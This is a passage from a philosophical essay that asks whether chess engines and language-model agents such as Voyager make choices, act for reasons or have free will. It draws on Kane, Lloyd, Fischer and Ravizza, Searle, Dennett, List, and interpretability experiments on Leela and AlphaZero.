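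Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane supposes that this conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny indeterminacies in its neurons. One network of neurons represents her moral reasons and another her ambition, and each creates noise that interferes with the other. When one network reaches a threshold, she has made her choice. Either way, she succeeds in doing something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses at that moment.

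Kane supports this with simpler cases in which chance is an obstacle. A man tries to break his wife's favorite glass table by swinging his arm down on it, but indeterminacy in his nerves leaves open whether the blow will be hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't plausibly blame chance. By the same reasoning, if random faults in a computer's circuits might have spoiled its search for a checkmate but it found the mate anyway, we should still credit the search. So indeterminism somewhere in the process needn't stop a move from being the program's own.

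The tie between B and C is different because the program was not trying to play B despite interference from the counter. It had nothing in favor of B that it didn't also have in favor of C. The businesswoman has strong reasons on both sides, which Kane describes as incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Shannon's evaluation function puts everything on a common scale. If a move loses a pawn but gives the pieces more room, the function adds up the loss and the gain before the program compares the move with others, so no conflict is left when the program chooses.

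A program closer to Kane's model could have one network trained to win and another trained to play instructive moves, with physical noise from each disturbing the other. It would play the move of whichever network reached a threshold first, so part of the program would have been working towards either result. But Kane describes a single person who wants both things and struggles with herself, and this might be just two systems competing inside one machine. A self-forming action also has to shape the agent's later purposes, whereas breaking a tie does not change an ordinary engine's evaluation function. AlphaZero's early games did shape its later standards, but they all served the single goal of winning.

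None of these programs has the kind of conflict that Kane describes, though a language-model agent might come closer if it were instructed both to explore a world and to protect its companions. It could generate text that weighs one aim against the other, but any chance in the outcome would come from the software that picks each fragment of text, not from the conflict between the aims. That software normally uses pseudo-random numbers, which are determined.

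The conflict probably doesn't answer the luck objection even for the businesswoman, either. Suppose she goes through exactly the same struggle twice, stopping once and walking on once. Her conscience explains why she stopped and her ambition explains why she walked on, but neither explains why one network reached its threshold before the other. Kane is right that she is better placed than someone who tosses a coin, since she acts on her own reasons either way. But she could have had the same reasons and made the same efforts in a deterministic world, so indeterminism doesn't seem to give her more control. Kane could answer that he wants indeterminism for a different reason, to keep the causes of her character from all tracing back to things outside her.

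### Why the programmer has to run the program

A deterministic program can also be unpredictable, even to the person who wrote it. The programmer knows the evaluation function and the minimax rule, but the move depends on the scores at the ends of the branches, which nobody knows until something computes them. An engineer who checked one position a second without a break would need more than six years to check the positions Deep Blue examined in one second. In practice, finding out what such a program will play means running it or a copy of it.

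The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that this kind of unpredictability explains why we feel free. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes or no to a question. Some programs never finish, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether it will finish. It follows that no general procedure can predict every decider's answer. This result doesn't apply directly to a chess program that has to move before its time runs out, so Lloyd gives a second argument for deciders with a time limit T, counting silence as a no:

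1. Number all the deciders, and let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to question k within the time limit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. Suppose that some program can always compute f within the time limit.
3. Then we can build a contrary decider, g. Given any number k, it works out how decider k would answer question k and gives the opposite answer, so g(k) = 1 − f(k, k).
4. Since g is also a decider, it has a number, and we can give it its own. Its answer is then 1 − f(g, g). But f(g, g) is by definition the answer that g gives, so g would have to give the opposite of its own answer.
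5. This is impossible, so no program can always compute f within the time limit.

A program can still compute f if it has more time, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) also notes in discussing Lloyd. Lloyd uses a similar argument to show that a decider can't in general answer questions about its future decisions as quickly as it can make them. He concludes that even a fully determined decider has to go through its decision, or something equally laborious, to learn what it will decide.

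Lloyd sometimes claims more than his proof shows. He says that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof shows only that a method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. It allows shortcuts in particular cases, such as using alpha-beta search to predict a plain minimax program's move with less work than the program does. A faster computer could also do the same steps sooner.

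### Lloyd's test

Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behavior and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions? Lloyd says that a decider who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will, and that one who answers yes to all four is lying.

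A thermostat fails Lloyd's test because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the criteria, since it allocates memory to itself as well as to apps and has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. However, the test is about whether something believes it has free will, not whether it has it. Lloyd points out that a trivial machine wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would pass, and we wouldn't have to believe it.

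A chess program meets some of these conditions. Its search includes its own later moves, so it models its own behavior to some extent. It sometimes predicts its next move wrongly, because it searches that position, two half-moves ahead, less deeply than it will when the position is on the board. But it cannot ask itself Lloyd's questions. A language-model agent can answer them fluently, but its answers might be no more informative than the wired machine's, because it learned from text in which people describe themselves as free.

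Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, doubt that unpredictability produces even the feeling of freedom. They attribute the feeling to recognizing that there are choices and that settling on one takes more computation, as when a theoretical machine facing a chess position recognizes that it has several moves and must keep computing to find the best. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nothing has it, but they say that such a machine can still exercise free will by choosing the option it believes is best.

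### Simple rules, surprising behavior

Another argument is based on an analogy between the mind and games like chess and Go. These games have simple rules and involve no hidden information or chance, yet nobody can predict how a game will go. Perhaps what we call free will is also just the product of deterministic rules whose results are too complex to predict.

This analogy is flawed because the rules of Go don't determine anyone's moves. They allow 361 placements for the first stone, and the player's own way of choosing determines which one is played. Conway's Game of Life, which Blum and Blum use as an example of a deterministic world, is a better comparison, although it has no players. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbors. Even a small starting pattern can develop in ways that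 are very hard to predict without running it.

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. He used it to argue that failing to find the laws behind some behavior doesn't show that there are none. The program is also an example of unpredictability without freedom, because nobody would say that it freely chose its numbers.

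Proudfoot gives appearances a larger role. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind, and she argues that he thought of free will the same way. On this reading, a deterministic machine could be free because it appears free to a normal observer, much as an object can be red because it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, although its particles have no color. Her model for this observer is a teacher who trains the machine without knowing how it works inside. This is an interpretation, since Turing never says it about free will directly. It also raises the question of why the teacher's impression should count for more than that of an engineer who has read the code and is no longer surprised by what the machine does.

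List rejects unpredictability as a test of free will. He always chooses a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants because he prefers it, and his friends can predict this, but the choice is still his. Lloyd used to study the menu at his regular lunch place, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. A beginner can predict that a strong chess program will give checkmate when it can do so in one move. It would be odd to call this move less the program's own than the choice between B and C, which nobody could predict because it depended on the radium.

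In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that free will is not the same as unpredictability, but he tends to think it requires Knightian unpredictability, where one can't even give reliable odds. The program with the Geiger counter doesn't have this, because physicists can calculate the odds of an even count. An ordinary chess program doesn't have it either if someone can copy its complete state and run the copy. Aaronson knows that many people reject this requirement, and he would settle for the weaker claim that unpredictability has something to do with free will.

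The weaker claim may have some merit. If nobody can find out a program's move without doing the same calculation, then the calculation matters, and McCarthy was right to make it central to his account of choice. But the need to do the calculation doesn't show that the program chooses, because a weather forecaster may also have to run a simulation to the end to find out whether it will produce rain, and nobody thinks the simulation chooses the result.

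## Does a game-playing program act for reasons?

A chess player who moves her queen out of a knight's reach has a reason to do so, because the knight would otherwise take the queen, while a weather simulation has no reason to produce rain. Many compatibilists think this difference is what matters for free will. On their view, a choice is the agent's own if she makes it for reasons and would have chosen differently had the reasons been different. Philosophers use the term "reasons-responsiveness" for this capacity to recognize reasons and to act differently when they differ.

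### Guidance control

The best-known account of this kind is in Fischer and Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They say an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and moderately reasons-responsive. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, as opposed to a reflex or hypnosis.

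An agent can have guidance control without having alternatives. Suppose a learner steers a car to the right, and an instructor with a second set of controls would have turned it right anyway if the learner had tried to go left. The car was bound to go right, but the learner steered it. The account therefore avoids the dispute about whether a deterministic program could have played another move from exactly the same state. Guidance control depends instead on what the same mechanism would do if it faced different reasons.

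Whether a program acts for reasons depends on its receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and its reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza demand more of receptivity, because an agent's recognition of reasons must form a pattern that other people can understand. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a concert ticket but $2,000 is fine would not meet this requirement. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism would act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. This requirement is weak because people often know they should stop doing something and carry on anyway, and we still hold them responsible. Some critics think the reactivity requirement is too weak.

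### A threat on the board

A program that rejects move A because one of the opponent's replies wins two pawns would play A if that threat were gone. Its choices also follow an understandable pattern, since a program of this kind will give up a pawn to save its queen and give up its queen to avoid checkmate. A program jammed on move B would play B wherever the opponent's pieces stood, so it isn't receptive to reasons at all.

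A chess program's receptivity to reasons has gaps. It misses threats that lie deeper than it can search, and a neural network can have stranger gaps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster strength, with a rating of 2750, without searching. Its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. Losing a queen is just as bad in Chess960, so the network seems to recognize many reasons only in familiar kinds of position.

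A minimax program is almost automatically reactive, because it always plays the move with the highest score. Its search can miss a threat, but the program can't detect a threat and then ignore it out of pride, as a human player can.

### Letting a child win

Now suppose the opponent is a six-year-old who has lost four games in a row and is close to tears. A parent might see a checkmate and deliberately play something else. An ordinary chess engine will give checkmate without weighing the child's feelings against winning. Its input describes only the position, so the failure is one of receptivity.

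Many engines have an easier setting, but if the parent selects it, the parent has recognized the reason to use it, and the engine has not. A programmer could also add the opponent's age to the input and subtract points for beating small children. The engine would then respond to one more fact, but it would not respond to other reasons of this kind until somebody added those too.

One could see this as a limited form of the human capacity. People's receptivity is limited too. A player absorbed in the game may not notice that the child is upset, but we don't conclude that she moves her pieces for no reason. The parent who lets the child win, however, does more than notice an extra fact. She treats winning as something that may or may not be worth doing. For the engine, a fact about the position counts only through its effect on the score, and nothing can count against getting a good score.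 The programmer's penalty would change what the engine scores highly, but the engine would still be unable to evaluate whether a high score is worth having.

A chess engine seems to have a small capacity to choose between moves for reasons, but no capacity to weigh the game against anything else. Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility requires receptivity to at least some moral reasons. By that standard the engine isn't moderately reasons-responsive, though it may still choose its moves for chess reasons.

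A language-model agent is a harder case. If someone tells it that its opponent is six years old and upset, it may play a bad move on purpose, even though nobody wrote a rule about children. It can take in almost any reason that people can put into words, but the reason it gives for a move may not be what produced the move.

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. According to *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), this means taking an attitude towards mechanisms of that kind, so that one sees oneself as the agent of the behavior they produce. A chess engine can't do this because it has no view of itself. The same paper offers a counterexample to the whole account, in which someone meets both conditions but intuitively doesn't guide the action. If the counterexample works, even a program that did see itself as the agent of its moves might not be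 guiding them.

### Is the information there?

All of this describes the program from the outside, by how its move changes when the position changes. McCarthy's table of stored tic-tac-toe moves would pass the same test. To act on a threat, a program presumably needs something inside it that registers the threat and affects the move. List similarly requires that a free agent's beliefs, desires and other such states be the causes that make the difference to what it does.

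A neural network has no labeled terms like those in Deep Blue's evaluation function, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its numbers represent. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for AlphaZero's network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They calculated the values of many human chess concepts in positions from 100,000 database games. Some of the concepts were scoring terms from Stockfish, a conventional engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins.

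They then trained a probe for each concept. A probe is a simple formula, in this case a weighted sum, that tries to predict the concept's value from the 16,384 numbers in one layer of the network. For concepts that vary by degree, they measured its success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction, c̄ is the average value, and the sums run over positions the probe hasn't seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 training steps onwards, out of a million. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate grew more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves.

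McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all twelve where the estimate was too favorable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish accounts for such captures through search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently detects them directly.

AlphaZero also has concepts that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of these concepts, checked that another program could learn them, and made puzzles from them to test whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them.

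### Does the network use it?

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a program counts the opponent's pawns only to display the number on the screen. Anyone who inspected its memory could find the count, but changing it would alter the display, not the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A probe may also detect something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. To show that a program uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the move changes.

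In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, looks ahead. They removed the search, so the network had to pick a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

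Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice. They then ran the original puzzle again but replaced the numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives it.

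In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

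These results show that in some difficult positions, the network picks a move partly because of what it will be able to do afterwards. However, the researchers deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the seventh half-move, where the signal was weak but detectable. He also tested directly whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela chose each move about half the time. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other.

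The network may weigh two continuations within a single pass, which complicates McCarthy's distinction between calculating and playing a first guess. Cruz says he can't definitively tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

More direct evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied a network with no built-in search procedure or explicit model of the game. They used probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction.

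When drawn on the board, the answers typically formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent began with a short route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could make the agent form and carry out different plans by changing the numbers that encoded these routes. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists largely of individual examples like the change of route, and they studied a single agent on an eight-by-eight grid.

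### Finding the mate and playing something else

A network can also find a good move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate.

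The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and disrupting it made the correct move even less likely. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network rated the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's choice in 97.0% of cases. But most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to favor safe play. Changing the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before.

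In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity, although Sandmann and colleagues don't make the comparison. It resembles a cautious player who sees a winning sacrifice and can't bring himself to play it. But that player believes he ought to make the sacrifice, whereas an early layer's top move is only a stage in a calculation, and the researchers had to cut the calculation short to see it. The complete engine also finds most of these moves if it has enough time to search.

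Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to find out why one such mistake happens. They approximated the layers of a newer Leela network with simpler parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. One feature tends to respond to squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate. They removed features one at a time and measured how the probability of each move changed.

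In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive role of White's pawn on g2. This is much like how one would explain a human player's mistake. But the features' labels are only approximate. The label "queen threats" was accurate 67% of the times its feature was active, and the feature responded to only about a tenth of such threats.

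Together, the experiments make it hard to deny that something in these networks plays the part of a reason. A future checkmate is a reason to sacrifice a knight, and Leela contains information about that checkmate which makes the sacrifice more likely. But a cause can carry information without being anybody's reason. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a thermostat with dry ice held next to it "takes" the room to be cold and switches on the heating. Few people would say that the thermostat acted for a reason, even a mistaken one. Leela's states are much richer, since they represent future moves that may never happen. Whether that is enough for Leela to act for reasons depends on whether those states mean anything to it.

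### Searle's chess room

The philosopher John Searle thought that a program's symbols mean nothing to it, however well it plays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that even water running downhill could seem to be "ingeniously seeking the line of least resistance". In his main argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

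In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Searle applied the argument to Deep Blue. This time the man doesn't know how to play chess. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives stand for chess positions, and he follows a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back. With a good enough rulebook he wins, and the people outside think he is a fine player, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle said that Deep Blue was in the same situation, that its symbols stood for pieces and moves only because its programmers used them that way, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers.

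If Searle is right, a threat to the queen can cause Deep Blue's move but can't be Deep Blue's reason for it. This holds whether the book contains a table of moves or instructions for a full minimax search, because the man could follow either without understanding. Searle would presumably say that Leela's internal numbers, which track future checkmates, have meaning for the researchers but not for Leela.

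The usual reply is that the system that might understand chess includes the book, the man's notes and the whole procedure, while the man himself corresponds only to the computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorize the entire book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of the reply say that this assumes what it is meant to prove. The man would then be running a second system in his head, and his failure to understand chess wouldn't show that this system failed to, just as a neuron's failure to understand chess doesn't show that Kasparov fails to. Searle agreed that single neurons don't understand anything, but he held that brains produce understanding through their biological powers and not by running a program. The two sides still disagree about whether organization alone can be enough for understanding,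 and the example of the room doesn't show which is right.

Another reply is that symbols get their meaning from their connections with the world. A robot that can see, handle and cook rice has a better claim to know what the Chinese word for rice means than a man with a rule book. Searle said that a camera would only send the man more symbols. But chess needs much less connection with the world than Chinese does, because the word for rice refers to something outside the room, while a knight in chess doesn't refer to a horse. A knight is anything that moves and captures as a knight does, so people can play by mail or blindfolded, without any pieces.

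Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components in Leela that follow the knight's possible moves, and others for bishops and rooks. When they blocked those components from passing on what a piece could do after a future move, Leela usually became much less likely to choose the correct first move. If a knight is almost entirely defined by its role in the game, a system that tracks this role and uses it to select moves has much of what it takes to understand a knight. Searle could object that Leela has no awareness of any of this. The experiments don't show awareness, but it isn't obvious that a state must be conscious to mean something.

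Winning is harder to account for in this way. The rules define checkmate, and a network can represent it in detail, but the rules provide no reason to want it. A human player wants to win because she enjoys it, needs the prize money, or hopes to impress her father, and she can lose interest in winning if her opponent starts to cry. Nothing in Leela connects checkmate to anything beyond the game. Its states may well be about threats and knights, and may guide its moves much as a player's chess reasons do, but they include no reason for playing.

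## When should we describe a program as making choices?

Someone playing against a chess engine has to predict its next move, and the easiest way is usually to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. She can do this without deciding whether the engine's states mean anything to it. Dennett (1971) built a theory on this method in *Intentional Systems*, and other philosophers have since turned the theory into a test for free will.

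### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett describes three strategies an opponent could use to predict a chess computer's moves. He calls them the physical, design and intentional stances.

From the physical stance, she predicts what the machine will do from its actual condition and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the energy from her keystroke through every circuit to the printed reply. Nobody does this, because a computer has too many parts to follow, but only the physical stance lets her predict a breakdown, such as the computer failing to answer because it isn't plugged in. Dennett adds that quantum chance would cancel out inside a digital machine unless somebody had built in a radium randomizer or similar device.

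Someone who predicts the program's move from the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that each part does its job. She can choose how finely to divide the system into parts, which may be routines that propose and test moves, circuits that multiply, or single switches. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to find its move, and her prediction will be right as long as nothing breaks.

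From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. In the two-move example, she can predict its move in a few seconds. She assumes that the program wants to win and knows that one reply to A would leave it at −2. Nothing that bad can follow B, so she expects it to play B. She doesn't need to see the code or know that the program uses minimax.

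This shortcut is risky because it depends on the computer being well designed as well as in working order. An engine that stops searching halfway through an exchange may lose its queen, and an opponent who expects sensible play won't predict the blunder. She may also be wrong about what information the computer has. Its best move could depend, for example, on whether it has a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

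Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. In his view, the choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program, and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

Dennett says that his definition doesn't require the computer to really have beliefs. We will calculate the same move whether we call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". But he does require the computer to do more than store information. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read possesses its information in some sense, but not in the sense that would let him act on it, whereas a chess computer uses its information to select moves.

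Dennett makes modest claims about the chess computer. He calls its rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it is a machine for playing chess. He also puts "choose" in quotation marks when he says that it chooses a move.

### List's test

List makes the bolder claim that this method can tell us whether a system has free will. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

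- Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

To check the conditions, List asks whether describing the system as a chooser explains its behavior better than a description that leaves choice out.

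His definitions of belief and desire are undemanding. A belief represents what things are like, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. A chess program's record of the position seems to qualify as a belief, and its evaluation function as a desire.

List thinks anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. When we explain someone's action by her goals, we assume she had several options, evaluated them somehow and picked one on that basis. For example, a political scientist who explains why people voted for a party assumes they could have voted for another. These alternatives exist at the level of agency, and incompatibilists don't think that is enough for free will.

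Causal control needs a more careful definition. Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Her intention is the difference-making cause of that action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If she hadn't had the intention, she wouldn't have raised her arm.
2. If she had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would raise her arm then too.

The complete state of her brain generally fails the first of these tests. If one neuron had been slightly different, her brain would have been in a different state, but she would still have raised her arm. List therefore thinks an exact physical state is usually too specific to explain an action, even though some physical state always underlies the intention.

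A chess program passes both tests. When it plays move B, the difference-maker is that it rates B above A. If it had rated A higher, it would not have played B, and in similar positions where it rates B higher, it does play B. The exact pattern of bits in the computer is not the difference-maker, because moving some photographs to another part of the disk would change the pattern but not the move.

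### A function from positions to positions

It looks as though a chess computer has free will on List's account. He finds this counterintuitive and tries to avoid it by describing the computer without mentioning choices, goals or options. In this description, the system's possible states are the possible arrangements of the board, and a fixed function takes each state to exactly one next state. List says that this seems to explain the computer's behavior as well as a description in terms of choice does, and that it is simpler by some standards, so ascribing free will to the computer would be over-interpreting it. He reaches the same verdict on a thermostat, which we can describe as "believing" that the room is too cold but don't need to. He thinks we often do need the language of choice for people.

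McCarthy granted similar programs a little free will because they compute their options and compare the consequences, as a chess program does. List asks whether we have to mention those options and comparisons to explain what the program does.

It isn't clear that List's redescription avoids mentioning choice. He admits in a footnote that one could argue we haven't really eliminated choice if we need the program's objective function, the rule that scores its options, to define the function from positions to positions. We could write out the whole function as a table for tic-tac-toe, but a table for chess would have too many rows to write down or store. In practice, we would state the function by saying that the program goes to the position produced by the move with the best minimax value. That describes the program as listing options, evaluating them and selecting one, which are the steps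 List finds in every explanation by goals.

List could reply that a rule can mention a best value even when nothing has a goal. For example, a ball in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, and we could say that it minimizes its height. But we can also use the laws of motion to predict where the ball will stop, without comparing the other places it might have stopped. We have no similar substitute for the minimax rule. The program's code isn't one, because it consists largely of instructions for generating moves, scoring them and returning the best.

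List also says that if an AI system is so complex that we can't practically explain it without referring to intentions, we have the same kind of reason to ascribe free will to it as we have with people. If Dennett was right about the programs of 1971, the best chess computers already met that standard then, at least for anyone trying to predict their moves. List's verdict fits a tic-tac-toe table much better than Deep Blue.

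### Agents and devices

List's footnote cites Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) for the formal difference between explanations with and without intentions. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by its outputs for given inputs, and an agent when we describe it by the function it optimizes. Every system can be described either way. They calculate which description an observer should prefer after watching the system for a while.

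The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that an agent would have produced the observed actions, averaged over the goals it might have, and M_d is the same probability for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. The observer has to decide in advance how much weight to give each goal and rule. One option is to give a rule of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves its weight.

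Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, it can face 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (roughly 280 trillion) possible fixed rules. Described as an agent, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons by the quickest route and sometimes makes mistakes.

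| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

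The scores are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 6.85 lower than the device description, making it about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable. A simple turning rule explained the path of the triangle that turned at walls much better than the agent description did, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

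In another run, the triangle abandoned one balloon and went to a different one. This path fit the description of an agent with a single fixed goal worse than that of a device, with scores of 92.14 and 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its score improved to 30.30. Whether the path looked like a device's or an agent's therefore depended on what kind of agent the observer had considered.

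Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, informally, though they didn't run the calculation on a real game program. AlphaGo's policy network can play at a high level without search. A mechanical description of the network would require a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very simple. This counts against List's suggestion that the description without choice is simpler, at least for players of this type. It also counts against McCarthy, who would deny simple free will to a network that plays its first guess without comparing anything.

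But "it wants to win at Go" is short partly because it leaves out how to win. An observer who wants to predict the next move from this description still has to find a good move herself. A complete comparison should include that work, but it is surprisingly hard to decide where.

If a device can be any computer program, it can be a general planner combined with a goal, which is effectively an agent. Every agent can then be described as a device, and this description is longer only by the length of the planner. This is the problem in List's footnote again, since the device description can do as well as the agent description by containing it. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time spent planning, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest reducing the weight of agents to compensate.

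The result depends on these decisions, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and their probability subjective. The calculation uses only a program's behavior as evidence, so McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs, one of which calculates its moves while the other looks them up, would get the same probability of being agents.

### Voyager in Minecraft

Chess programs are awkward cases for List's conditions because their situation is so narrow. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the conditions to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. Players of this game explore a large world, gather materials and make tools, with no prescribed final goal.

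*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built around GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 has several jobs, each with its own written instructions. The part called the automatic curriculum proposes the next task. It receives a description of the character's surroundings, possessions and health, along with lists of the tasks the agent has completed or failed, and returns a single task, such as making a stone shovel.

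Another part then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the character lacks two planks, the game reports this, and GPT-4 revises the program. A third part, the critic, judges whether the task has succeeded and suggests corrections if it hasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to a different task.

When a program works, Voyager stores it in a skill library and retrieves the five most relevant programs from that library for each new task. GPT-4 doesn't change during play, so whatever Voyager learns is in the library and the record of its tasks.

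Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, but did so in just one of three runs.

Martela argues that the only viable explanation of Voyager's behavior is that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that it has functional free will, meaning that an observer can understand and predict its behavior only by assuming that it chooses freely. He doesn't claim that Voyager is conscious, or that its intentions interfere with physical causes. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, a news release from Aalto University, where he works, reports his view that the conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

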